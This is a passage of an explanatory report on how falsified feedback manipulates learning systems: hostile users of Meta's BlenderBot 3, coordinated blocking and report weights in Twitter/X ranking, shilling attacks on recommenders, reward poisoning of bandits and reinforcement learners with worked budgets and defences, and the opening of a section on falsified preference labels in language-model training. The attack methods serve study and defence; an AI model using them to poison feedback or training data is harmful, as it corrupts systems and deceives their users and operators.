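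The share also depended on publicity. Before the launch, Meta ran a small trial that it promoted with advertisements, and users were much less hostile. After news coverage began, many came to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive. A quiet trial may therefore give a developer little idea of how users will behave after a public launch.

Paid workers rated messages from both the people and the chatbot. They judged 75 per cent of people's messages good in ordinary conversations, but 46 per cent in adversarial ones. The chatbot's share fell less, from 86 to 77 per cent. Its replies were still four times as likely to be inappropriate in adversarial conversations (2.4 per cent, against 0.6 per cent in ordinary ones).

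Hostile users did not usually vote dishonestly. The paid workers agreed that 81 per cent of the replies given a thumbs up in adversarial conversations were good, compared with 92 per cent in ordinary conversations. Most of the chatbot's replies were good anyway, so a better test is how much more often liked replies were good than replies without a vote. The difference was 7 percentage points in ordinary conversations and 4 in adversarial ones. Hostile users' votes were therefore less informative, but discarding them all would have wasted some useful information.

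Honest votes could be unreliable too. When users had marked a reply inappropriate, the paid workers rated it good 46 per cent of the time, and when users had marked it nonsensical, 53 per cent of the time. Malice may explain some of these mismatches, but people often disagree about what makes a good reply.

### Training on the conversations

Xu and colleagues used the votes to train a reward model that classified replies as good or bad. With 94,428 public votes, its accuracy was 80.7 per cent. Removing users who disagreed with the model too often, one of the methods from SafetyMix, raised this to 82 per cent. Replacing the public votes with about a quarter as many careful ratings from paid workers (22,928) helped far more, raising accuracy to 88.8 per cent. Adding the filtered public votes to the paid ratings raised it to 89.2 per cent.

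The researchers next compared ways of training a smaller chatbot with 3 billion parameters. They scored each version by the share of its replies that the reward model rated as good. The original scored 83.3 per cent. When they trained it to imitate what users had written, the score fell to 79 per cent. People believe Tay was harmed in roughly this way. Training directly on the votes gave 85.1 per cent. The score reached 90.4 per cent when the researchers had the reward model rate all of the chatbot's past replies, including the great majority that nobody had voted on, and then trained the chatbot to favour the good ones and avoid the bad ones. A second round raised it to 94.5 per cent.

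A chatbot trained to satisfy a reward model can be expected to score well with it, so human ratings of the full-sized version are better evidence. For that version, Xu and colleagues ran three rounds of training and dropped positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages. Paid workers then rated a sample that left out conversations with unsafe content. They rated 94.4 per cent of replies from the new version, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3, and found 0.4 per cent inappropriate, compared with 1.3 per cent. In 957 conversations, members of the public also gave BlenderBot 3x more thumbs up (3.5 per cent of replies, against 2.1) and slightly fewer thumbs down.

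Training on the reward model's ratings improved the small chatbot's replies on average, but in the most adversarial conversations the share of safe replies fell from 64 to 60 per cent. The researchers fixed this with extra examples that taught the chatbot to change the subject when a conversation turned unsafe. At first it changed the subject far too often, so they varied the wording and added examples of harmless conversations where it should stay on topic. The share of safe replies then rose above 99 per cent, with little loss of quality. However, the same safety classifier selected the unsafe examples for training and graded the results, so the true figure may be lower.

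Meta released about 5.9 million messages from users who had agreed to share them, with identifying details removed, along with 154,000 pieces of feedback and the paid workers' ratings. Other researchers can therefore test their own filters on messages from real trolls, which they could not do with Tay.

BlenderBot 3x is the clearest documented use of Ju and colleagues' method after their own experiments. It is uncertain how much the method contributed, because Xu and colleagues did not compare full-sized chatbots trained with and without the filter. Neither paper shows that Meta or any other company later used the method in a commercial chatbot.

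## Engagement signals and coordinated users in social media ranking

On a social network, people's reactions to a post help determine how many strangers see it. In April 2023 MITRE (2023), which runs the main public catalogue of software flaws, added an entry on Twitter's recommendation algorithm, CVE-2023-29218. According to the entry, groups of accounts could lower a target's reputation score by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting it together, and some had done so in March and April. In June MITRE marked the entry "disputed" and added Twitter's reply that the unfollow, mute, block and report buttons and their effect on ranking were "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability".

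An Argentine developer read Twitter's recommendation code the day after the company published it and wrote on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that the design allowed "coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse". CyberScoop's *Twitter’s recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds* reports that another user told Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, that botnets and activists were already harming accounts this way. Musk offered a million-dollar bounty "if convicted".

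There is little evidence that the attacks worked. The entry names no target and gives no reputation score from before or after an attack. Its references are the developer's complaint, the code, a blog post and three tweets. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that lists exploitation as "none", which seems to conflict with MITRE's text.

The developer has a strong case even if Twitter intended every part of the design. Twitter may have wanted blocks to affect ranking without intending to let a botnet control which accounts strangers see. An attacker needs only ordinary accounts, and NIST rated the flaw as easy to exploit, with a high impact on availability. The target may have done nothing wrong, gets no warning and has nobody to appeal to.

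Twitter also has a strong reason to let blocks and reports affect ranking, because otherwise the system would keep recommending harassers and spammers to new people. But a thousand people who separately block a harasser can leave the same records as a thousand who agree to block a critic. Twitter can't solve this by fixing a bug, and a rule that ignores mass blocking would protect the harasser as well as the critic.

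People disagree about how much blocking an account should also hide it from other users, though hardly anyone would object to hiding it from the user who blocked it.

### What a report counted for in 2023

Twitter used neural networks to predict how each viewer would react to each tweet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains the central formula. The system multiplied the probability of each reaction by a weight and added up the results:

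score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Tweets with higher scores appeared higher in the feed. Twitter changed the weights often, so it stored them outside the code and published them separately. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which simulates the ranking, uses the published weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the penalties as −74 for negative feedback, such as marking a tweet "not interested", and −369 for a report, which is 738 times the weight of a like in magnitude.

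Suppose the system predicts that a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking a tweet, a 2 per cent chance of retweeting it, a 1 per cent chance of replying and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it. Leaving out the other reactions, the score is

(0.1 × 0.5) + (0.02 × 1) + (0.01 × 13.5) − (0.0001 × 369) = 0.168

If false reports lead the system to raise the predicted probability of a report to 0.05 per cent, an increase of only four reports per 10,000 views, the score falls to 0.021. The chance of a like would have to rise from 10 to almost 40 per cent to make up the loss.

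This doesn't mean that one report cancelled 738 likes, because the formula used predictions about the current viewer, not a count of past reactions. False reports could change those predictions only if Twitter trained the model on them and it then predicted that other people would react the same way. Twitter released neither the trained models nor their data, so outsiders couldn't test how many reports this would take. An 88 per cent fall in the score also doesn't mean an 88 per cent fall in readers. Narayanan similarly warned that multiplying paying subscribers' scores by two to four, as Twitter did, wouldn't necessarily multiply their reach by the same amount, because reach depends on how users and the algorithm keep responding to each other.

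The reputation score in MITRE's entry is a separate number. Twitter called it TweepCred and calculated it with PageRank, a method that gives an account a high score if other high-scoring accounts follow it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the score through the version of the code released in September 2025, after Twitter had become X. The code converts PageRank to a scale from 0 to 100:

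reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank)

It then lowers the result for accounts that follow many more people than follow them. Because of the logarithm, an account that loses half its PageRank drops by less than four points before that adjustment, and one that loses about 85 per cent drops by ten.

If the score worked this way in 2023, fake accounts were a poor way to lower it. They can withdraw only follows they have given, and follows from accounts that nobody else follows add little to the score. A campaign among the target's real followers could do more damage. Mutes, blocks and reports aren't part of the network of follows, so they would have to work through the predicted reactions or moderation. MITRE's entry seems to treat these separate routes as one.

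It is also unclear how much the reputation score mattered. The code includes a search filter for accounts with low scores. The score is only one of the inputs to the ranking model for the main feed in the 2025 version, and Bekavac and Mayer could not determine how much it affected the rankings.

### What X has published since

The 2025 release contained 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default, and X kept the real values private. In January 2026 X published a new system built around a version of Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI. X (2026) wrote in the notes to a May update that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. TweepCred, the reputation score in MITRE's entry, was such a feature, so the main feed probably no longer uses it. But the new model still predicts whether a viewer will block, mute or report, and each of these predictions still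 lowers a post's score.

X published the weights on 13 August 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted analysis of the code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. Users soon repeated the earlier mistake by claiming that one report cancelled 468 likes. X now explains in a code comment why this is wrong. Reports are so rare that their small predicted probability needs a large weight to have any effect. If a post's predicted penalties exceed its predicted rewards, the system ranks it below every post with a positive balance.

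X has kept adjusting the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the December code, a user named Mick put the weight of a like at 0.708 and the weight of "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. The weight of a like rose proportionally more over the same months, so the penalty relative to a like fell from about 86 times to about 79 times.

A false report therefore can't subtract a fixed amount from a post's score, but coordinated reports might still have an effect through training or moderation. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains that the model uses each viewer's history, including blocks and mutes. So a block should affect the blocker's own feed most. But X trains one model for all users, and nobody has published a measurement of how much a blocking campaign changes its predictions for other users.

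Users still suspect such campaigns. *Outside the system* (Byline Times, 2025) described bots that replied to posts and then immediately blocked their author. The economic historian Phil Magness, who had seen the same thing, thought the bots did this so that the algorithm would treat the target as someone many people were blocking. The writer's posts seemed to reach fewer people, but the writer said it was hard to know whether Magness was right.

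Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, reported that X users can now check their posts for restrictions. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, anyone who has posted at least ten times in the past month can get a file of any labels X has put on their account or posts. This partly answers the complaint about "no recourse", but a target whose posts were ranked lower only because of the model's predictions would find no label in the file.

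X is also trying to limit manipulation in the other direction. Mick found new labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. If a post has the label for replies, the system is meant to leave predicted replies out of the post's score, although one of the switches that control this isn't in the public code. False blocks are harder to catch in this way, because the target's posts contain no sign of a campaign against them.

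Publishing the weights could help attackers choose which reactions to fake. Narayanan accepted this risk in 2023 but didn't think it justified secrecy, since platforms can detect manipulation and make their algorithms more resistant. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders also can't be sure the published code is what X runs.

### Fake profiles and false associations

Besides lowering the score of one account or post, an attacker can make a recommender falsely associate items with each other, so that it shows an item to people who never asked for it. Researchers call this a shilling attack. The attacker creates fake users whose viewing, listening or ratings link the target item to popular ones.

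Consider a simple music service that measures how closely two songs are related:

similarity = listeners to both songs / √(listeners to the first × listeners to the second)

Suppose a hit song has 1,000 listeners. A related song has 200, of whom 60 also play the hit, so the similarity between the two is 60 / √(1,000 × 200), or 0.13. An obscure song has ten listeners, none of whom play the hit. An attacker opens 50 accounts that play both the hit and the obscure song. The similarity between those two songs rises to 50 / √(1,050 × 60), or 0.20, and the service recommends the obscure song to the hit's fans ahead of the related one. If the hit had 100,000 listeners, the same 50 accounts would raise the similarity to only 0.02. An attacker with few accounts therefore does better by targeting moderately popular songs.

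Modern recommenders learn to place users and items in a space with many dimensions, where similar ones lie close together. Fake accounts move the target closer to popular items, and deleting those accounts later may not undo the change.

*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) measures an attack's success by how much it changes the target item's predicted rating or ranking. The fake data can include written reviews as well as ratings, which makes language models useful to attackers.

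Fake accounts that behave alike, such as fifty that play only the same two songs, would be easy to spot. To try to avoid this, *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and Yuan, 2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of AI often used to generate images. The model gradually refines random noise into a fake user who will promote the chosen item. Its training also encourages the fake users to differ from one another, which should help them evade detectors that look for groups of similar accounts, like the one Ramachandran and colleagues used on webmail voters. Qiao and colleagues describe their fake users as highly effective and indistinguishable from real ones, though an experiment can test the second claim only against the detectors it includes.

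In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), the attacker can add accounts but knows nothing about the recommender's parameters or training procedure. The attacker must keep the fake profiles below a set level of abnormality. The researchers train the recommender on the real and fake accounts together. They then measure the percentage of genuine users in a set-aside test group whose top recommendations include the target.

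Both papers describe laboratory attacks, not incidents on a real platform. The 2026 attack runs over several rounds and uses the fake data from all of them. A real platform might delete some of the attacker's accounts between rounds, and the attacker would then have to keep replacing them.

### When is coordination an attack?

Fans can use much the same method as a shilling attack without fake accounts. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes an experiment, conducted with Celestine Mendler-Dünner, in which a group of fans tries to promote a little-known artist. The fans add one of the artist's songs to playlists they already control, and choose its position in each so that a recommender trained on the playlists will suggest the song more often. The researchers tested this on a model that a major streaming platform had released. They concluded that such strategies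 can be effective "while not necessarily being adversarial".

The fans own the playlists and do want people to hear the song, although a platform could object that they chose its position to influence the algorithm, not because it sounded best there. A record label that did the same with 10,000 invented listeners, however, would be lying about how many people cared.

Coordination among users may even help the platform. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a game between users and a recommender that can learn their tastes only imperfectly. It compares users who follow their own interests with a group that deliberately engages with an item the recommender has been suppressing. Under common assumptions about a platform's goals, strategies that work for the group also benefit the platform. This makes sense if the recommender had underestimated how many people would enjoy the item, because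 the group's engagement corrects the mistake. The paper also tests group strategies on data from Goodreads, a book review site, and reports a survey of how people try to influence what others see.

These findings don't justify a blocking campaign. When fans promote a song, many other songs usually lose a few recommendations each. A blocking campaign concentrates the harm on one person, who may lose an audience or an income. It also gives the platform no new information about what other users would like to see, unless the blockers are typical of those users.

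Whether a signal is honest also depends on what the button means. People who block someone because they don't want to see that person's posts are using the block honestly, even if a friend suggested it. Reporting a post for abuse is closer to making an accusation, so someone who reports a post they know is within the rules is giving false evidence, whether they act alone or in a group.

On this view, using fake accounts or making knowingly false reports is an attack, while real people who openly agree to stop following someone are expressing an opinion. It's unclear from MITRE's entry which of these happened in March and April 2023. A platform often can't tell either, because it records clicks but not the reasons for them.

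A platform can still limit the damage without judging anyone's motives. It could apply a block fully in the blocker's own feed but give it much less weight elsewhere, and follow Bursztein's advice not to let reports trigger penalties directly. The user who complained to Musk suggested counting only blocks, mutes and reports from accounts with a blue check, which Twitter was then selling by subscription. That would make botnets more expensive, but it would also ignore harassment reports from everyone who doesn't pay, and it wouldn't stop an organised group of subscribers.

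## Reward poisoning of simple learners: what can be proved

A bandit is a simple learner that repeatedly picks one of several options. Researchers have proved how little an attacker needs to falsify to take over some bandits, and how much protection certain defences give. These proofs depend on exact assumptions about the attacker, which few real attackers meet. Outsiders can't do a similar calculation for X, such as how many false reports it would take to bury a post.

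### How a bandit chooses

Suppose a help page shows each visitor one of two answers and then asks whether it solved the problem. "Yes" gives a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. The good answer solves the problem for 80 per cent of visitors. The poor answer solves it for 30 per cent, but recommends a particular repair company. Researchers call such options arms. The learner doesn't know either percentage at the start, so it tracks each arm's empirical mean, which is the average reward so far.

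The best-known way to stop a few unlucky results from putting the learner off the good answer is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, which picks the option with the highest score:

score = empirical mean + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, and n is the number of times the learner has picked that option. The second term is a bonus that is larger for options the learner has tried less. After 1,000 rounds, an option with 10 tries gets a bonus of 1.18, and one with 900 tries gets 0.12.

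Each round's regret is the success rate of the best option minus that of the option picked, so each showing of the poor answer adds 0.5. If all visitors are honest, UCB shows the poor answer about 90 times in 100,000 rounds, for a total regret of about 45, and about 130 times in 10 million rounds. Its regret grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### Taking over UCB with a few hundred false answers

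Now suppose the repair company wants the page to show the poor answer, which becomes the attack's target. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, imagined an attacker who sits between the world and the learner and can change each reward on its way. The attack repeats four steps:

1. The learner picks an option, and the attacker sees the choice and the true reward.
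2. If the learner picked the target, the attacker passes on the true reward.
3. If it picked anything else, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's mean below the target's, with a safety margin for chance.
4. The learner updates its means and picks again.

The attacker can succeed with little falsification because UCB is a good learner. Once the target option looks best, UCB rarely tries the others, and the attacker has to falsify rewards only when it does.

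Suppose the attacker changes enough "yes" answers to "no" that the good answer seems to work 10 per cent of the time. Its true rate is 80 per cent, so the attacker must falsify 70 per cent of its results. UCB loses interest in the good answer when its score falls to the target's. Ignoring the target's own small bonus, this happens over 100,000 rounds when

0.1 + √(2 ln 100,000 / n) = 0.3

The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so n = (2 × 11.5) / 0.2², or roughly 580. The attacker falsifies 70 per cent of those results, or about 400.

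These figures are slightly too high because they leave out the target's bonus, which is 0.015 by the end, when UCB has picked the target about 99,500 times. Including it gives n = 23.03 / 0.215², or about 500 picks and 350 falsified results. Both calculations ignore luck by treating the success rates as exact. The table applies the second calculation to other attacks.

| Attack | Picks of the good answer | Picks of the target | Falsified results |
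|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99,910 | 90 | 0 |
| Lower the good answer's rate to 10% | 500 | 99,500 | 350 |
| Lower the good answer's rate to 0% | 230 | 99,770 | 185 |
| Raise the target's rate to 90% | 1,730 | 98,270 | 59,000 |

With 350 false results, the attacker leaves about 50,000 visitors with unsolved problems. The attack would need only about 550 false results over 10 million rounds. Promoting the target directly requires far more, because the learner picks the target nearly every time and the attacker has to lie in most of those rounds.

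Jun and colleagues proved more generally that, with high probability, UCB under attack picks each option other than the target at most 2 + (9σ² / Δ₀²) × ln T times in T rounds. Here σ measures how noisy the rewards are, and Δ₀ is an extra margin that the attacker chooses. In a simulation with two options and 10 million rounds, UCB picked the target in all but two rounds. Without the attack, it picked the target 156 times. They also attacked a learner that usually picks the option with the highest average reward so far and occasionally picks at random. It chose the target 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

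UCB picked the other option only twice because the simulation put no limit on the size of a false reward. One hugely negative reward can keep an option's average low for a very long time. On the help page, the worst an attacker can do is turn a 1 into a 0. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards limited to this range. It shows that an attacker can set every reward to 0 unless the learner picked the target, as in the third row of the table. The attacker doesn't need to know the true success rates or how the learner works. If the learner's regret normally grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so does the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards, on average.

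Rangi and colleagues also proved that UCB withstands attacks whose total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of rounds. UCB keeps trying every option, whatever rewards it receives. Their version tries each one at least ln(t / 2) times in t rounds, or about 11 times in 100,000 rounds. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) describes an attack on UCB whose total change to the rewards grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm. The two results are compatible because this attack requires that there be no limit on how much it can change a single reward.

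### Learners that withstand some false rewards

While Jun and colleagues were working on the attack, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) were designing a defence. Their paper, *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, was motivated by fake reviews and click fraud, such as a bot that keeps searching for terms that bring up a rival's advertisement and never clicks on it. They started from a learner that tries all options in turn and permanently drops any that falls clearly behind. An attacker can make this learner drop the best option by falsifying the first few results.

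Their defence runs several copies of this learner, called layers, and randomly assigns each round to one of them. The fast layers get most of the rounds and drop options early, while the slow ones get few rounds and take much longer. A layer that handles one round in a hundred receives, on average, about a hundredth of the false rewards, which makes its decisions more reliable. If a slow layer drops an option, the faster layers must drop it too.

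The defended learner's regret grows in proportion to C, the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards, and the operator doesn't need to know C in advance. Lykouris and colleagues proved that regret must grow this way for any learner that has logarithmic regret on honest data.

In their bound, C is multiplied by the number of options and divided by the gap between the success rates, so an attack does more damage when the options are nearly equal. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, removed the division by the gap. Their method, BARBAR, never drops an option for good. It works in stages, each about four times as long as the one before. At the start of a stage it estimates how far each option trails the best, using only results from the previous stage, and gives the weaker options fewer tries. A lie therefore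 loses its influence over time, and the attacker needs more lies to distort each longer stage. For K options, BARBAR's regret is at most a constant times

K × C + the sum over the worse options of (ln T / gap) × a small logarithmic factor

BARBAR's published constants are large enough to matter in a product. With two options, 100,000 rounds and a 5 per cent allowed chance of failure, they make the first stage about 17,600 rounds long and the second about 70,300. On the help page, BARBAR would show both answers equally often throughout both stages, so about 44,000 visitors would see the poor answer even if nobody attacked, compared with about 90 under UCB. An engineer could choose smaller constants, but the proof would no longer apply.

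Later work has adapted these guarantees to other learners, including ones that compare options in pairs. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) presents the first methods with such guarantees for a type of learner that ranks items in a list, which is closer to what a search engine or recommender does.

### Why the attacks and the guarantees don't conflict

Gupta and colleagues proved that BARBAR's losses grow only in proportion to C. This seems to conflict with the attack that Rangi and colleagues describe, which should take over BARBAR with little corruption because BARBAR has nearly logarithmic regret on honest data. Both results are correct, because the two attackers act at different times and the two papers measure corruption differently.

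In the attack, the learner picks an option before the attacker decides whether to falsify the reward. In Lykouris and colleagues' model, the attacker must set a reward for every option before the learner picks. The attacker may know how likely the learner is to pick each option, but not which one it will pick. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any option's reward, even if the learner picks a different option.

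An attacker who must commit before the learner picks has to falsify 70 per cent of the good answer's results across all 100,000 rounds to make it look 10 per cent successful. That is 70,000 false results, compared with 350 for an attacker who can see the pick first. This protection depends on the learner choosing at random. UCB doesn't, so an attacker who knows its rule and the past results can work out its next pick and falsify results only when necessary.

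Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, looked for defences against the attacker who sees the choice first. Randomness doesn't help here, so they make the learner more cautious. It tries all remaining options equally often and drops one only when its mean trails the best by more than

2 × (√(ln(2KT / δ) / n) + C / n)

Here n is the number of times each option has been tried, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The term C / n accounts for the largest shift an attacker could have caused in a mean.

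On the help page, with δ = 0.05 and no allowance for an attack, the learner would drop the poor answer after about 250 tries. Setting C to 350 raises this to about 2,100 when nobody attacks, so the protection adds about 1,900 showings of the poor answer. If an attacker does turn 350 good results into bad ones, the learner drops the poor answer after about 3,000 tries, whereas UCB showed it 99,500 times under the same attack.

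However, the operator has to set C high enough. Wang and colleagues also give methods that work without a value for C, but the damage to these can grow with the square of C. An attacker whose budget grows like √T can then ruin the learner. Over 100,000 rounds, √T is only about 316, though the exact budget needed depends on constants. They also adapt a trade-off from earlier work. If a learner's regret on honest data is R, an attacker with a budget proportional to R can make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Learners that make fewer mistakes with honest users can therefore be taken over with a smaller budget.

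### Checking some of the rewards

The operator can avoid this trade-off by obtaining some rewards that the attacker can't alter. The help page's owner might phone some visitors to ask whether the answer worked. Rangi and colleagues propose that the learner check every reward while it compares the options, then choose the best one and ignore all later feedback.

With two options, checking ln T / gap² results for each keeps the chance of settling on the wrong one below 1 in T. For the help page, with 100,000 visitors and a gap of 0.5, this is 11.5 / 0.5², or 46 checks per answer. So 92 phone calls would be enough, even if the attacker falsified every other result. A learner that doesn't know the gap beforehand needs more checks, but the number still grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Rangi and colleagues proved that no method can restore normal regret with substantially fewer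 checks.

The operator needs many more checks when the options perform almost equally well. If the two answers worked for 80 and 75 per cent of visitors, the same formula would require about 4,600 calls for each answer. If the operator can make only a fixed number of checks and the attacker can tamper without limit, full recovery is impossible over a long run.

The page also stops learning once it settles on a winner, so it would keep showing the good answer after a software update had made that answer useless. Rangi and colleagues propose a version of UCB that keeps learning and checks rewards as it runs, with a similar guarantee.

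### Learners whose choices have consequences

In most reinforcement learning, unlike in bandit problems, an action changes the situation the learner faces next, so an attacker may have to steer the learner into a particular situation before teaching it the wrong behaviour there. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) illustrated this in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* with a row of five positions. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 1, so the learner should always move right. The attacker wants it to walk left into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end.

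The learner estimates the total future reward from each action in each position, and counts each later reward at 90 per cent of the one before. Changes to the rewards add up over successive steps, so an attacker who can change each reward by Δ can eventually move an estimate by up to 10 × Δ. To reverse the learner's preference, the attacker has to close the gap between the estimates for the best action and the one the attacker wants. In this example the attack is impossible if Δ is below 0.0069, and Zhang and colleagues proved that it is possible above 0.132. They suggest designing rewards so that good actions are much better than bad ones. Multiplying every reward by ten wouldn't help, though, if the attacker could then make changes ten times as large.

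An attacker can do much better by tracking what the learner has learned so far. A fixed attack changes the reward for a given action by the same amount each time, and must wait for the learner to reach distant positions by chance. An adaptive attack first rewards the learner for going to the farthest position that matters, teaches it the wrong action there, and then moves on to the next. Under an adaptive attack with the limit Δ = 1, the learner deviated from the attacker's plan in about 30 of 100,000 steps. Under a fixed attack with Δ = 0.2, it deviated in 9,430. These figures aren't directly comparable because the limits differ, but Zhang and colleagues also tested both kinds of attack under the same generous limit, on rows of 3 to 12 positions. The time needed grew exponentially with the length of the row for fixed attacks, but roughly in proportion to it for adaptive ones. When Δ was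 only 0.1, adaptive attacks lost their advantage.

These figures measure how long the attacker takes to succeed, not how much reward the attacker falsifies. The attack also requires access to the learner's internal estimates, which outsiders rarely have.

In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) attacked learners that use neural networks, without knowing the learning method or how the simulated world worked. Their only goal was to make the learner perform badly. Lowering rewards at random moments mostly failed, because it affects good and bad actions alike. Two attacks that started from a random policy worked better. One punished the learner whenever it followed that policy, and the other punished it whenever it didn't. In a maze, the first attack may punish the only correct turn at some junction, so the learner never finds the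 exit.

The researchers falsified between 0.5 and 20 per cent of training steps in eight standard simulations, including balancing a pole and making a two-legged robot walk. They judged each attack by the best policy the learner found at any point, which is a demanding test for the attacker. At least one of the two methods usually did serious damage, but exceptions included one learner landing a simulated spacecraft.

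*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) extended the approach to an attacker who wants the learner to adopt a particular policy. The attacker subtracts more reward the further an action is from the desired one. Suppose the learner's actions are normally within a fraction δ of the best ones on average, and it fails to learn with probability p. The total change to the rewards over T steps is then at most (δ + p) × T × the largest single penalty. With δ = 0.02, p = 0.01 and a largest penalty of 1, the total over a million steps would be at most 30,000. For a fixed δ and p, this limit grows in proportion to T, so it is much weaker than the logarithmic result for bandits. It also assumes that the learner can still learn efficiently from the altered rewards.

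### Problems that resist cheap poisoning

In an ordinary bandit, the attacker can lower one option's average reward without affecting the others. Many practical learners instead describe each option by a few features and learn how much each feature is worth. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, found that sharing features between options can make some attacks impossible without large total changes to the rewards.

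Their example has three options with two features each, which could stand for articles on a news site. Let the first number be an article's political slant, negative for left and positive for right, and the second its quality:

- neutral article: (0, 1)
- right-leaning article: (1, 2)
- left-leaning article: (−1, 2)

Suppose each point of rightward slant and each point of quality is worth 1 to readers. The articles then earn rewards of 1, 3 and 1. An attacker wants the site to show the neutral article almost every time, with total tampering that becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds. The attacker can't keep falsifying the neutral article's reward, because the site would show it in almost every round. The learner will therefore estimate correctly that quality is worth 1.

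The attacker can therefore lie only about the value of slant. If the learner estimates this value as a, it will predict a reward of 2 + a for the right-leaning article and 2 − a for the left-leaning one. These predictions add up to 4 whatever a is, so at least one must be 2 or more, and the neutral article, at 1, can never look best. Without the left-leaning article, the attacker could succeed by making the learner estimate a as −2.

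Resistance to poisoning depends on what the attacker wants the learner to choose. On the same site, an attacker could promote the left-leaning article with little tampering by teaching the learner that slant is worth −1 and quality is worth 0. The left-leaning article would still earn its true reward of 1, while the neutral one would seem to earn 0 and the right-leaning one −1.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to problems with several steps, again assuming that rewards and the effects of actions depend linearly on known features. An attack is feasible if some set of false rewards would make the attacker's policy the best one by a positive margin in every situation it leads to, while leaving the rewards for following that policy unchanged. The attacker can then succeed with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly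 than the number of rounds. If no such rewards exist, a successful attack needs a total change that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even against a standard learner with no special defence.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, including one with a running robot that the attacker wanted to run backwards. These tasks aren't linear, so they first trained a model to describe them in approximately linear terms. Because training involves chance, the test classed the same task as vulnerable in some descriptions and robust in others. They collected 100 descriptions of each kind for every task. The attack achieved its goal in 97 to 100 per cent of the vulnerable cases, but also in 7 to 12 per cent of those classed as robust. They warn that there may be no guarantee for the original task, so an operator couldn't treat a "robust" result as proof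 that a real system is safe.

### Which assumptions fail in a product

The bandit attacks that need little tampering work only if the attacker can see and change other people's feedback. Jun and colleagues point out that large companies often use separate systems to choose options, collect rewards and update the learner, and that an attacker could alter the data as it passes between them. An insider or a hacker might be able to do this. The repair company has only fake accounts, so it can't change an honest visitor's "yes" to a "no".

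The company can only add ratings of its own, which costs far more than falsifying results. Suppose its accounts make up a constant share q of the visitors, and always say "no" to the good answer and "yes" to the poor one. The good answer's apparent success rate becomes 0.8 × (1 − q), and the poor answer's becomes 0.3 × (1 − q) + q. These are equal when q is one third. The company would therefore need more than 33,000 of the 100,000 visits, compared with 350 falsified results, and its costs would grow in proportion to the page's traffic. It would need fewer visits if its accounts could choose which answer they saw, as click-fraud bots do when they search for a particular advertisement.

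Most of the attacks also assume the learner updates after every round, so the attacker can respond to each choice. Many products update in batches, as BlenderBot 3 did, so an attacker can't stop as soon as the target looks best.

The defences' guarantees for bandits assume that honest success rates stay the same, and count any change as corruption. Lykouris and colleagues mention a restaurant that becomes less pleasant during building work next door. If a software update cut the good answer's success rate from 80 to 30 per cent for 10,000 rounds, this would add about 5,000 to C without any attacker. The guarantee would then allow too much regret to be of much use.

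Checking rewards works only if there is a true reward to compare them with. A shop can confirm that a customer bought something, but when people rate a joke or a chatbot's manners, their opinion is the reward. The operator can at best ask other people, who may disagree, as Meta's paid workers often did with BlenderBot 3's users.

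## Falsified preference labels in language model training

To preference-tune a language model, developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. People can falsify this record, called a preference label. A paid labeller can deliberately pick the worse answer, a contributor to a public dataset can swap labels before uploading them, and anyone can vote dishonestly on an open comparison site. A chatbot's ordinary users, by contrast, can vote only on that chatbot's answers.

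### How one label changes a model

A reward model gives each answer a score. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A beats B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce

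loss = −ln P(labelled winner beats labelled loser)

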